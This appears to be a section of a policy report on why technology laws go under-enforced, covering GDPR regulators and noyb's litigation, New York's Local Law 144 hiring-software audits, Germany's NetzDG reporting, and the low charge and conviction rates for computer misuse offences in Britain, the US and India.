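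Cases where outsiders had to force a decision are better evidence of a lack of will. noyb attributes €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in fines between 2018 and 2023 to its own litigation. Meta's €1.2 billion fine in 2023 came after more than ten years and three rounds of litigation against the Irish regulator, at an estimated cost of over €10 million. The law and the facts evidently supported a large fine, but the regulator had not imposed one without pressure.

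But a shortage of resources could also explain this record. noyb chose the cases, developed the legal arguments and paid for years of litigation, work that an underfunded regulator might have been unable to do. Lack of money and lack of will can reinforce each other. A regulator that expects a company to appeal every decision has reason to avoid starting a case it cannot afford to defend.

### Is the lead-authority system itself at fault?

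Gentile and Lynskey argue that the way the GDPR divides work between countries is part of the problem. In practice, the lead authority decides how wide an investigation will be and has most of the say over the penalty, although it is formally a first among equals.

The main example is the Irish investigation of Twitter, which led to the Board's first binding decision in 2020. The Irish regulator examined only whether Twitter had followed the rules on reporting a data breach. Other regulators thought that Twitter had also failed to protect the data properly, but the Irish investigation had not collected enough evidence for the Board to decide that question. The German side suggested a fine of between €7.3 million and €22 million, and Ireland imposed €450,000.

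The Board can have more influence than it had in the Twitter case. It could have asked for a wider investigation of Twitter, though that would have meant starting almost from the beginning. In its next dispute, over WhatsApp, it was firmer, and the fine increased fourfold.

The system also gives countries a weak incentive to pay for enforcement. Taxpayers in Luxembourg fund investigations that protect people in Sweden or Slovakia, and a small country may value the companies that have settled there. Fines go to the lead authority's state, as noyb notes. This should encourage enforcement, but a government cannot count on that income when it sets a budget. Some regulators have bypassed the lead authority. France fined Google over cookies under a separate privacy law that the lead-authority system does not cover, and France's highest administrative court upheld the decision.

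The European Data Protection Board adopted no binding decisions in 2025, for the second year running. It presents this as progress in building consensus, which may be right, since the number of final decisions rose. However, a regulator that thinks a draft decision is too lenient may also stay silent because a formal objection takes a lot of work and seldom widens the case, so the absence of disputes doesn't show that regulators agree.

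The lead-authority system cannot fully explain why fines are rare, because it applies only to cross-border cases and fines are rare in domestic cases too. Gentile and Lynskey themselves attribute many of the shortcomings to how regulators use the rules. They think much could improve without a new law if the Board were firmer and the European Commission took action against countries that fail to cooperate. Brito Bastos and Pałka (2023), in *Is Centralised General Data Protection Regulation Enforcement a Constitutional Necessity*, go further and argue for moving enforcement to the EU level. A central regulator would remove the conflict between national interests, but it would still need money and the will to use its powers.

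### What is known about compliance

The enforcement gap depends on what companies do, so counting fines does not measure it. Lancieri (2022), in *Narrowing Data Protection's Enforcement Gap*, reviewed 25 studies of the GDPR and California's privacy law and concluded that practice fell well short of what the laws require. The article gives two main reasons. Companies know much more about their use of data than consumers or regulators do, and many data markets have so little competition that dissatisfied customers have nowhere else to go. Both let a company appear to comply while protecting its business model.

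If Lancieri is right, larger budgets would help regulators discover more but would not alone give consumers an alternative. The review is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the largest GDPR fines and so cannot show whether those fines changed companies' conduct.

In 2025, 32 regulators examined how organisations handle requests to delete personal data, and 764 organisations responded. The regulators found recurring problems, but the responses may understate them, because organisations that answer a regulator may be more careful than those that do not and have good reason to describe their practice favourably. A survey by noyb asked data protection professionals what persuades companies to comply. About 67 percent said that a fine against their own company would influence its decision-makers, and 62 percent said the same of fines against other companies. This supports the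 idea that fines deter, though the survey measured professional opinion rather than changes in conduct.

### The new procedural rules

In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation on how its data protection authorities handle cross-border cases. It came into force on 1 January 2026 (McCann FitzGerald, *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*), but the Irish law firm Arthur Cox (2025) says it applies only from 2 April 2027.

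The main change in the EU's new procedural rules for cross-border GDPR cases is a set of deadlines. CADE's *EU adopts new procedural rules to streamline cross-border GDPR enforcement* (2025) reports that an investigation should normally take no more than 15 months, with up to 12 more for complex cases. Simple cases that need less cooperation between regulators have a limit of 12 months. The regulation also sets common rules on which complaints are admissible, so a lead authority has less room to reopen that question. Complainants and companies gain stronger rights during the procedure. The European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement* describes further measures, including decisions that complainants can contest and a procedure for resolving complaints early.

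A missed deadline does not invalidate the eventual decision, but it can count against the regulator if a complainant goes to court over its inaction. This makes delay easier to challenge, at least for complainants who can afford to sue.

The deadlines put pressure on regulators that are unwilling to act, but they do not give underfunded regulators more staff. An overloaded regulator could meet them by settling more cases early or investigating each one less thoroughly. Faster closure would therefore be weak evidence of better enforcement unless the share of cases that end in a legal finding also held steady or rose.

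The regulation keeps what the Council of the European Union (2025) calls a "decentralised enforcement system", so lead authorities remain in charge and national governments still set their budgets. Matheson's *New Era for Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* notes that the regulation does not cover purely domestic cases. It also excludes cross-border cases that began before 2 April 2027, so the complaints that have already waited longest will get no deadline.

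## What happens when companies know the technology better than their regulators?

A regulator with enough money and time can still fail to enforce a technology law if it can't judge what a company has built. Many of these laws set general requirements, such as appropriate security. The company is usually the first to decide what they mean for a particular database or hiring tool, because it builds the product before any regulator looks at it. Its lawyers interpret the law, managers turn that interpretation into internal policies, and staff learn to follow them. When a regulator or judge later asks whether the company complied, those policies are often the most detailed answer available. An official who lacks the skill to work out a better one tends to accept them.

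### How a company's reading becomes the standard

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the best-known theory of this process, legal endogeneity, from the history of employment discrimination. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left open what employers had to do to comply. Employers set up anti-discrimination policies, complaint procedures and special offices, and personnel managers and lawyers promoted these as what the law required. In time judges began to treat the existence of these measures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, often without asking whether they worked. The law is "endogenous" because its meaning comes partly from the organisations it regulates.

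*Let's Talk* (2019), a review that applies Edelman's book *Working Law* to financial regulation, identifies three contributing factors: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries who interpret the law for companies. The lack of outcome measures is probably the hardest to overcome, because without them a critic can't easily show that a procedure has failed.

*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) applied the theory to data protection. Waldman, a law professor, interviewed engineers, privacy staff and executives of firms that sell compliance products, and watched product demonstrations and industry webinars. Companies pointed to training sessions, audits and paper trails as proof that they obeyed privacy law, even where these did little to protect anyone. They also tended to treat their duties as a way to avoid legal risk to themselves. Some laws encourage this.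 The GDPR, as Waldman points out in *Industry Unbound*, explicitly relies on companies' own privacy staff to interpret it and monitor compliance. Some newer laws go further and have AI developers write the safety frameworks they must then follow.

Some paperwork is useful. An inventory of personal data may protect people, because a company can't reliably delete data it has never listed. Legislatures also leave statutes open to interpretation on purpose, so that companies aren't tied to one technique. Waldman's interviews show how empty compliance comes about but can't show how common it is. New York City passed a law that makes companies publish numbers, which should give better evidence.

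### New York City's law on hiring software

Local Law 144, which New York's city council passed in late 2021, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It covers "automated employment decision tools", which score, rank or filter candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex and race, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

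Each audit reports impact ratios. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female ones. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is

0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule." Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating this law, but the published figure might help someone sue under another law.

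The statute covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and the department had to define that phrase. It held two rounds of public comment, postponed the start twice, and issued final rules in April 2023, three months before enforcement began. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that, under the rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

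This definition can exempt a tool that has more influence than one it covers. Suppose one employer gives a software score 30 percent of the weight in its decisions and splits the rest evenly among seven other criteria. The law applies because each of the other criteria counts for only 10 percent. If a second employer gives the same score 45 percent and an interview 55 percent, the law does not apply, because the interview counts for more than the score.

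In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) studied how the definition came about by reading the 46 comments from the last round of consultation and interviewing 17 people who worked with the law, mainly auditors. Civil society groups had asked the department to drop the "substantially assist" test, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups asked to keep it, and it stayed. Interviewees who knew the drafting process said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied for a weaker definition. The phrase was already in the statute the council passed, so the dilution came from the narrow meaning the department gave it.

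Employers decide for themselves whether they need an audit. The answer depends on how much weight they give the software's score. Outsiders cannot see that weight, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge the employer's conclusion. Two employers can therefore use identical software and reach different conclusions.

### Why a missing audit proves no breach

About four months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both.

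These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be hiding a bad result, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance", because a researcher can count the employers that visibly comply but can't work out how many should have. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using the tools for New York jobs because of the law, but a researcher counting published audits could not tell that change from evasion.

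The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell students, so it provides little evidence about retail or warehouse jobs. The students also did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants.

Some employers do seem to be hiding results. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish it. The incentives favour this. One violation that lasts all year costs at most

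365 × $1,500 = $547,500,

while a low published ratio could become evidence in a discrimination suit that costs far more. The statute doesn't make clear whether violations count per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement, so the real maximum may be higher. But an employer that publishes nothing is also less likely to face a penalty.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. The reports covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, although an industry survey found that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants. Not all such software falls under the law, so the gap again doesn't prove that any particular company broke it.

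In 53 percent of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. In the smaller Cornell sample, only 9 of 386 ratios were that low. The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one puts the audit in the 53 percent. If one ratio in 43 is low and the low ones are distributed at random, about half of audits with 30 ratios will contain at least one.

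The larger problem is the quality of the audits. About 16 percent of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and some auditors filled in the scores with a random number generator, so those scores had nothing to do with the tool. In 83 percent of the audits, race or sex was unknown for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question, 70 percent of the ratios could fall below 0.8. That is an extreme assumption. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share would be 28 percent.

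Many of these weak audits are legal. The rules allow test data when an employer has too few real records, and they let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data. Local Law 144 closely fits Edelman's conditions because its scope is ambiguous, it sets no minimum result, and auditors and lawyers interpret it for the employers who pay them.

### How the city checked the audits

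In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The city department had examined the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. These involved audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that sells bias audits and so benefits when employers expect strict enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same figures.

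The 17 are potential violations, and some may turn out to be disputes about vague rules, but it is hard to attribute the gap between one and 17 to vagueness alone. The department also took its 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, so it checked employers that had at least tried to comply. A similar review of employers that published nothing would have been harder and probably more useful.

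The department had access to expertise through the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but did not consult the office when deciding on potential violations. It also did not use its own enforcement workbook. The department said that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. That explains why it did not search for violations, but not why it made so little use of the help it had.

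The department received few complaints about hiring software. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's public hotline about it, 75 percent of their calls never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Better call handling would only partly fix the problem, because rejected applicants seldom know how much a software score affected the decision.

Sources disagree about what the department may do without a complaint. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller's staff concluded that it could act on its own initiative. The department's review of 32 companies supports the staff's conclusion for public documents, but does not settle whether the department may demand a company's internal records without a complaint.

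In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, and most publish nothing, so the department had little chance of seeing any. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to consult the technology office, check that audits are renewed every year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. The department may therefore handle the cases it receives better but still leave most employers unexamined.

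### Facebook's complaint form

Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, or NetzDG, gave social networks even more control over the evidence. It required networks with at least two million German users to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within seven days. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year had to publish a report every six months. Library of Congress' *Germany* (2019) gives the figures from the first reports, published in July 2018:

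| Platform | Complaints | Posts deleted | Where users found the NetzDG form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 886 | 362 | On a separate page in the Help Center |
| YouTube | 215,000 | 58,000 | In the normal reporting menu for each post |
| Twitter | 265,000 | 29,000 | In the normal reporting menu for each post |

Complaints made through the usual button beside a Facebook post counted as complaints under the company's own rules, and Facebook left them out of its report. It reported 886 complaints about 1,704 posts and deleted about 21 percent of those posts. That rate looked normal beside roughly 27 percent for YouTube and 11 percent for Twitter. Only the total number of complaints looked oddly low, and only when compared with the totals for the other two platforms.

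The Federal Office of Justice, which enforces the act, did not accept Facebook's version. In July 2019 it fined the company 2 million euros, out of a maximum of 50 million, for an incomplete report, because the form was "too hidden" and the figures covered only a fraction of users' complaints about illegal posts. Facebook said it would appeal, and the case was still pending in October 2021, more than two years after the decision (Peukert, 2022, *Das Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz*).

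The fine may still have changed Facebook's conduct a little. By Peukert's figures, NetzDG complaints to Facebook rose from 1,050 in the first half of 2019 to 4,274 in the second, though this was still tiny compared with the numbers YouTube and Twitter had reported a year earlier. When the federal government later introduced a bill to amend the act, the printed text described some reporting channels as still too complicated or hidden.

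By June 2020, the Federal Office of Justice had opened 1,462 cases, only one of which had led to a fine. Most of the cases began with users who complained that a network had not deleted a post. The office had closed about half of these, because the post was not illegal under the act or because one mistake did not prove a systemic failure. An incomplete report is much easier to prove, which helps explain why the only fine concerned reporting.

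Facebook received few complaints under the NetzDG, but it removed millions of hateful posts worldwide under its own Community Standards. In a later NetzDG report, Meta (2023) describes checking posts against those standards first, then considering German law for posts that pass. YouTube and Twitter followed the same order, so the statutory definition of an illegal post decided few cases. Peukert thinks the act nevertheless helped push the networks to tighten their own rules. Compliance as a company defines it can therefore be stricter than the law, but the public then has to judge it by the company's own categories.

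### Would experts, auditors or better data help?

Hiring specialists is the obvious remedy, and the EU's AI Office has taken on technical staff to evaluate AI models. Sivan-Sevilla's article in Issues in Science and Technology describes how companies eagerly exploit differences in expertise between GDPR regulators. New York's experience shows that the procedure must also involve experts, since the city had them but the department hardly used them. Even an expert engineer could not have determined from a website how much weight an employer gives a score.

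Outside auditors can supply skills that a small regulator lacks, but under Local Law 144 the audited company chooses and pays them. The law requires auditors to have no financial stake in the employer or the tool, but it has no licensing system for them. Many of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed had audited companies they already worked with. For some early audits, employers used another of their own departments, having decided that this counted as independent. Two interviewees said that consulting paid better than audits, which gives auditors a reason not to upset clients. US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, but New York has no such rule for auditors of hiring software.

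Not every auditor objected to working closely with clients. One said that working with them on their record-keeping had made better audits possible, which is plausible given how much data was missing. But the published results give some reason for suspicion. One auditor awarded tools a "pass" on various standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had awarded a "fail", though clients may have chosen not to publish failed audits.

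A regulator could assign auditors at random and pay them from a levy on employers, so that auditors did not depend on pleasing clients. This would not settle what counts as a proper audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave auditors, or a future standards body, to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick records that gave "stellar results".

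Auditors also need data that the employer may not have. Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, but vendors usually hold the model and much of the data, and auditors described confidentiality agreements and long negotiations over access. The city placed no duties on vendors mainly because few are likely to be based there, so a state or national law could cover more of them. Access does not help, however, if the records were never made. One audit client had no information on applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male.

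Researchers can sometimes work without a company's cooperation. Public software measures how websites track their visitors, and academics had used one such tool in 70 peer-reviewed papers by late 2022. The tool can't observe what happens on a company's own servers, where hiring software ranks candidates and where, as Sivan-Sevilla concedes, the most worrying practices probably take place.

Changing the duty may be cheaper than any of these remedies. Wright and colleagues would have the law cover every tool that reduces a candidate to a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Employers would then have to pay for some audits that reveal nothing, because the law would include tools with little influence. But an investigator could establish whether the law applies by looking at the software. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit audits in a standard format to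 a public register, so that they can't quietly replace old audits. The register would also allow the kind of comparison that exposed Facebook's complaint count, which German journalists noticed without access to the company's systems.

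## Why do so few cybercrimes end in a conviction?

When someone breaks into a computer, the police usually start without a suspect, whereas a regulator checking an employer's hiring software knows which employer to ask. Britain's Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990 and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) from 1986, but police in England and Wales still bring roughly one charge for every 900 recorded cases of the offence.

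### From incident to court in England and Wales

The Computer Misuse Act covers gaining unauthorised access to computers, impairing them (for example, by spreading a virus), and supplying tools for either. No single dataset tracks an offence from start to finish, so this table combines several.

| Stage | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Survey estimate of incidents against people in private households | 817,000 | Year to June 2026 |
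| Offences on record at the national reporting centre | 62,241 | Year to June 2026 |
| Offences on record at the national reporting centre | 55,576 | Year to March 2025 |
| Referrals to police forces | 2,202 | Year to March 2025 |
| Charges or summonses | 61 | Year to March 2025 |
| Offences reaching a first court hearing | 197 | Year to March 2025 |
| Prosecutions | 45 | 2020 |
| Convictions | 43 | 2020 |

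The top two figures come from the UK's statistics office, the ONS. Recorded offences equal about 8 percent of the survey estimate, but that overstates how often individuals report, because businesses can also report to the centre and the survey leaves them out. Turner, in *ONS*, cites an earlier survey finding that victims reported about one offence in 14.

Most recorded offences never reach a police force, because a national bureau screens the reports and passes on only those with a viable lead. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* shows that referrals fell by 35 percent in a year when recorded offences rose by 36 percent. Charges fell from 147 to 61, though part of that drop may reflect the trouble London's Metropolitan Police had submitting its data. The next edition, *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026), left out computer misuse while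 the reporting centre moved to a new system.

In answer to a parliamentary question, the Solicitor General said that 197 offences reached a first hearing (Parallel Parliament, *Cybercrime*, 2025), more than three times the number of charges in the police data. The figures may differ because one defendant can face several charges and because agencies such as the National Crime Agency do not have to report outcomes to the bureau. Even the higher figure is only about 0.35 percent of recorded offences. The charge rate was 4.7 percent for residential burglary and 18.5 percent for shoplifting, where shops often have the thief on camera.

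Few cases fail in court. In Parallel Parliament's *Computer Misuse Act 1990 Debate* (2022), an MP cited prosecution and conviction figures for 2020 that imply a conviction rate of 96 percent. The Register's *Worry not* (2019) put the rate for 2018 at nearly 90 percent. Prosecutors seem to take only strong cases to trial. Official court figures normally count each defendant once, under the most serious offence, so they record a hacker whose main charge was fraud only under fraud.

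### Comparing the figures with the United States and India

US federal prosecutors probably bring no more than a few hundred cases a year in which a CFAA offence is the lead charge. That is few for a country with more than five times the population of England and Wales, but it is a poor measure of how many intrusions go unpunished, because one case can cover a great many of them. *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (Krebs, 2026) describes a New Jersey indictment that covers 120 intrusions and at least $115 million in ransom payments. The indictment combines computer fraud with wire fraud and money laundering, and a count by lead charge would put it under only one of these. States also prosecute hacking under their own laws.

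India's totals count only the cases that police formally register, which are a small part of the complaints that reach the national cybercrime portal. Oneindia reports 101,928 cybercrime cases for 2024, of which 72.6 percent related to fraud, so the closest British equivalent is fraud and computer misuse combined. In the year to March 2025, the public reporting centre for England and Wales recorded 354,622 such offences, or about 570 per 100,000 people. India's rate was 7.3, which surely understates how much cybercrime Indians suffer.

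India's conviction rate is also hard to compare with Britain's. English prosecutors normally charge only if they think a conviction more likely than not, so weak cases drop out before trial, whereas many reach a judge in India. The Indian rate is the share of completed trials that end in conviction. In Punjab it was 20.8 percent in 2024, according to The Quint's *NCRB 2024 cybercrime rises overall crime drops*, and 93.3 percent of cases were still pending in the courts. Some Indian states lose cases earlier, however. The Goan's *Poor conviction rate hallmark of Goa cybercrime* reports that Goa registered 77 cases in 2024, and that police filed formal accusations in three and secured no convictions.

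Comparisons within India over time also need care, because new criminal codes that took effect in July 2024 changed some definitions. Even within Britain, nobody can follow one kind of attack through the courts. The Ministry of Justice told Parliament that its database does not separately identify cases of ransomware, malware or phishing (Parallel Parliament). The safest comparison is probably between computer misuse and other crimes in England and Wales, where the gap is far too large for differences in counting to explain.

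### What a prosecutor has to prove

Suppose a company's server log shows an intrusion from a particular IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. An investigator asks the internet provider which customer was using that address at that second. Many providers share one address among hundreds of customers and can't tell them apart without the port number, which the company's log may not contain. If the intruder used a virtual private network, the address leads only to the network's operator, which may keep no logs.

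Even the right internet customer's name identifies only a household or an office. To show who was at the keyboard, investigators look for stolen files on a laptop, messages about the attack, a payment, or a login to a personal account from the same connection minutes earlier. In 2003 an English jury acquitted Aaron Caffrey, a teenager whose computer had launched an attack that disrupted the port of Houston. He said someone else had controlled the machine through a hidden program. The prosecution's expert found no trace of one, but Caffrey replied that it could have erased itself. Because the jury had to be sure of his guilt, a possibility like this was enough for an acquittal.

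The prosecution must also show that the access was unauthorised and that the defendant knew it. This is easy to prove against an outsider who guessed a password, but harder against an employee who had one. In *DPP v Bignell* (1997), two police officers asked computer operators to look up records on the Police National Computer for private purposes. The High Court held that this was not an offence under the Act. Two years later, the House of Lords took a stricter view in another case, ruling that permission to see some data does not extend to other data of the same kind. The US Supreme Court narrowed the equivalent American offence in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

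British law requires an intention to get into a program or data for the offence of simple access, but recklessness is enough for impairing a computer. The most serious offence, section 3ZA, covers acts that cause or risk serious damage to, for example, human welfare or national security.

Some CFAA offences also depend on a minimum loss. Intentionally damaging a computer is normally a felony only if the victims lose at least $5,000 within a year, though other harms, such as damage to ten or more computers, also qualify. Loss includes the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. If an engineer spends 40 hours on repairs at $100 an hour, the loss is $4,000 and the offence is probably a misdemeanour. Another $1,500 for an outside consultant raises the loss to $5,500 and makes the offence a felony. Most companies that hire professional help will pass the threshold, so it mainly excludes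 small attacks on individuals. The British Act has no minimum loss.

Home Office figures suggest that most cybercrime cases fail because police do not identify a suspect. In the year to March 2025, police closed 4,667 computer misuse offences, and in 3,535 of them (76 percent) they had identified no suspect. Of the other 1,132, police closed 916 because of difficulties with the evidence, including 587 in which they had both a suspect and a victim who wanted them to act. The figures do not show what police were unable to prove in those cases. But police can name a suspect from a subscriber record alone, so identity was probably the weak point in many of them too. Disputes over authorisation or loss arise only after investigators have found someone to accuse.

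### India's certificate rule

Digital evidence can be persuasive and still be inadmissible. India has had an unusually strict rule since 2000, when Parliament added section 65B to the Indian Evidence Act. A party that offers a copy of an electronic record, such as a printout of call data or a disc with camera footage, must also supply a certificate that identifies the record, explains how the copy was produced, and gives details of the device involved. A person responsible for the device or for the relevant activity must sign the certificate.

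Courts did not enforce the certificate requirement consistently at first. In 2005 the Supreme Court allowed phone records without a certificate, under the general rules for copies of documents. It reversed this position in *Anvar P.V. v. P.K. Basheer* (2014). Anvar had lost a state election in Kerala and challenged the result using CDs of his opponent's campaign songs and speeches. He had no certificate for the copies, so the court excluded them and his challenge failed. The judges reasoned that electronic records are easy to alter and that the special rule for them overrides the general ones.

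In 2018, a smaller bench relaxed the certificate rule for parties that do not control the device, which caused new confusion. *Arjun Panditrao Khotkar v. Kailash Kushanrao Gorantyal* (2020) restored the strict version with some exceptions. The original device needs no certificate, so the owner of a phone can bring it to court and testify about it. If the holder of a record refuses to sign a certificate, the party can ask the judge to order one. A party that has done everything possible to get a certificate and failed may be excused. In *Arjun Panditrao*, the court accepted video recordings that election officials had made and repeatedly refused to certify.

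The rule has contributed to acquittals in serious cases. In *Ravinder Singh v. State of Punjab* (2022), the Supreme Court acquitted a man of murdering two children after excluding uncertified call records. In January 2025 it acquitted Chandrabhan Sanap, whom a lower court had sentenced to death for the rape and murder of a young software engineer. The prosecution's station camera footage had no certificate. Both prosecutions had other weaknesses, and neither involved hacking, but hacking cases depend almost entirely on electronic records.

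The Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, the evidence statute that India passed in 2023 and brought into force in July 2024, keeps the certificate and adds to it. Under section 63, the person in charge of the device signs one part and an expert signs another. The form must also include a hash value, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash is a better test of tampering than a signature. But the second signature means that police need an expert for routine evidence, in a country where forensic laboratories already have long backlogs.

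The opposite approach has proved dangerous in England. Until 2000, prosecutors there had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that computers work unless there is evidence otherwise. More than 900 people who ran local post offices were convicted in cases linked to Horizon, a faulty accounting system, and most could not get the data they needed to challenge it. The case for making prosecutors vouch for their records is strong, although India's certificate would not necessarily have exposed Horizon's faults.

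### Evidence held abroad

The attacker, the victim and the company that holds the messages are often in three different countries. Prosecutors traditionally obtain foreign evidence through mutual legal assistance. A prosecutor sends a request to a central office at home, which checks it and forwards it to its counterpart abroad. Officials there check it against their own law and may need a court order before the company has to hand anything over. The evidence then returns by the same route. The European Commission has estimated that this process takes ten months on average, and the company may delete its connection logs well before then.

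The EU's e-evidence regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, lets an authority in one member state send an order for data directly to a service provider's office or legal representative in another. The provider normally has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. A separate preservation order requires the provider to keep data for 60 days, with a possible extension, while the authorities prepare a full request. A provider that ignores an order risks a penalty of up to 2 percent of its worldwide turnover.

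Safeguards are stricter for more sensitive data. A prosecutor can order a provider to disclose the name and address behind an account for any criminal offence. A judge or court must approve orders for the content of messages and for most data about who contacted whom. These orders are limited to offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years and a list of others that includes attacks on computers. In many of these cases, the authorities in the provider's country also receive notice and can object.

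The regulation should help most with identifying the person behind an account, the step where many investigations stall. It covers providers that offer services in the EU even if they store the data elsewhere. It does not help when a hosting company ignores European law or a country refuses to extradite a suspect, and it cannot make a provider decrypt messages. Britain is outside the system, but since 2022 an agreement with the United States has let British authorities send orders for data in serious criminal cases directly to American companies.

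### Scarce specialists and the choice of cases

Few police forces could mount even one investigation as large as the one that followed the August 2024 hack of Transport for London, which runs the capital's public transport. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the attack cost an estimated £29 million in damage and £10 million in lost income. The investigation took nearly two years and involved the FBI, Europol, the Australian police and several British agencies. It led to two convictions, which were only the second ever under section 3ZA.

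Britain has concentrated its expertise in a national cyber crime unit and a network of regional ones, but their work has grown faster than their staff. Forbes Solicitors, a law firm, calculated that recorded fraud and computer misuse offences rose by 88 percent over five years, while posts in cyber and economic crime teams rose by 31 percent. There were 448 offences for each post, up from about 311 in 2020 (Knowles, 2026, *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England*). Nobody investigates that many cases a year, and most of these offences never reach a specialist, but the ratio shows why the national bureau has to screen so heavily.

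Screening favours suspects who are easy to find. In research at Royal Holloway, University of London, Crawford tested whether the Computer Misuse Act had caught the offenders Parliament had in mind. Computer Weekly's *The Computer Misuse Act and the characteristics of convicted hackers* reports that only eight of the 132 convicted people in the sample were highly skilled. Most had little or no skill, and they were usually former IT employees. An employer can often guess which former employee still had a password. The sample cannot show how many skilled hackers remain at large, but it would be surprising if only 6 percent of all offenders were highly skilled.

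Shortages also give prosecutors reason to accept a plea. The two men in the London case pleaded guilty on the first day of a trial that was due to last six weeks. In England, a defendant who pleads guilty at the first opportunity normally gets a third off the sentence, but only about a tenth on the first day of trial. US prosecutors have more to offer, because they can drop charges in exchange for a plea, and more than nine in ten federal convictions come from guilty pleas. A plea spares the prosecution from having to explain forensic evidence to a jury, but it also means that courts seldom rule on unclear parts of the statute.

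Older laws can be easier to use and carry heavier penalties. In Britain, simple unauthorised access carries at most two years in prison and fraud up to ten. A US prosecutor who charges wire fraud has to prove a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, but can avoid arguing over the meaning of "authorization". The maximum sentence is 20 years. Noah Urban, an American linked to Scattered Spider, the group behind the London attack, pleaded guilty to wire fraud and identity theft and was sentenced to ten years in 2025. Because of cases like this, the number of convictions under computer crime statutes understates how many hackers go to prison. The Home Office figures suggest that the effect is small when British suspects are charged, since only six of the 61 charges were for an offence other than the one police had recorded. But police may record a hack that leads to theft from a bank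 account as fraud from the start.

The British government has proposed Cybercrime Risk Orders, which would allow restrictions on suspects during an investigation, before police can prove a case. Suspects who breach an order could be imprisoned. The orders are due in late 2027 or early 2028. One of the London hackers, Owen Flowers, was 17 when he was arrested and twice broke his bail conditions. Paul Foster of the National Crime Agency said an order might have let police arrest Flowers sooner, on information from American or Australian partners. Adam Pilton, a security consultant, doubts that the orders will work, because skilled suspects could hide their activity from the officers monitoring them. The orders would also create more work for specialists, who are already scarce.

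### How judges use their discretion

Most people convicted under the British Act do not go to prison. The Register analysed 11 years of data and put the chance of immediate custody at 16 percent. Those who did go to prison in 2020 received 15.7 months on average, and the average fine was £1,203. For most of the Act's history, judges had no sentencing guideline written for these offences, so they worked from general principles and earlier appeals.

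Much of the leniency probably reflects who gets caught. *Inside out* (2019), a study of British arrests and prosecutions from 2010 to 2018, found that people who offended at work committed offences that were less technical and were less likely to receive a custodial sentence. Many other defendants are young and have no record. A light sentence for an employee who looked up a neighbour's file does not mean that judges consider hacking a minor crime.

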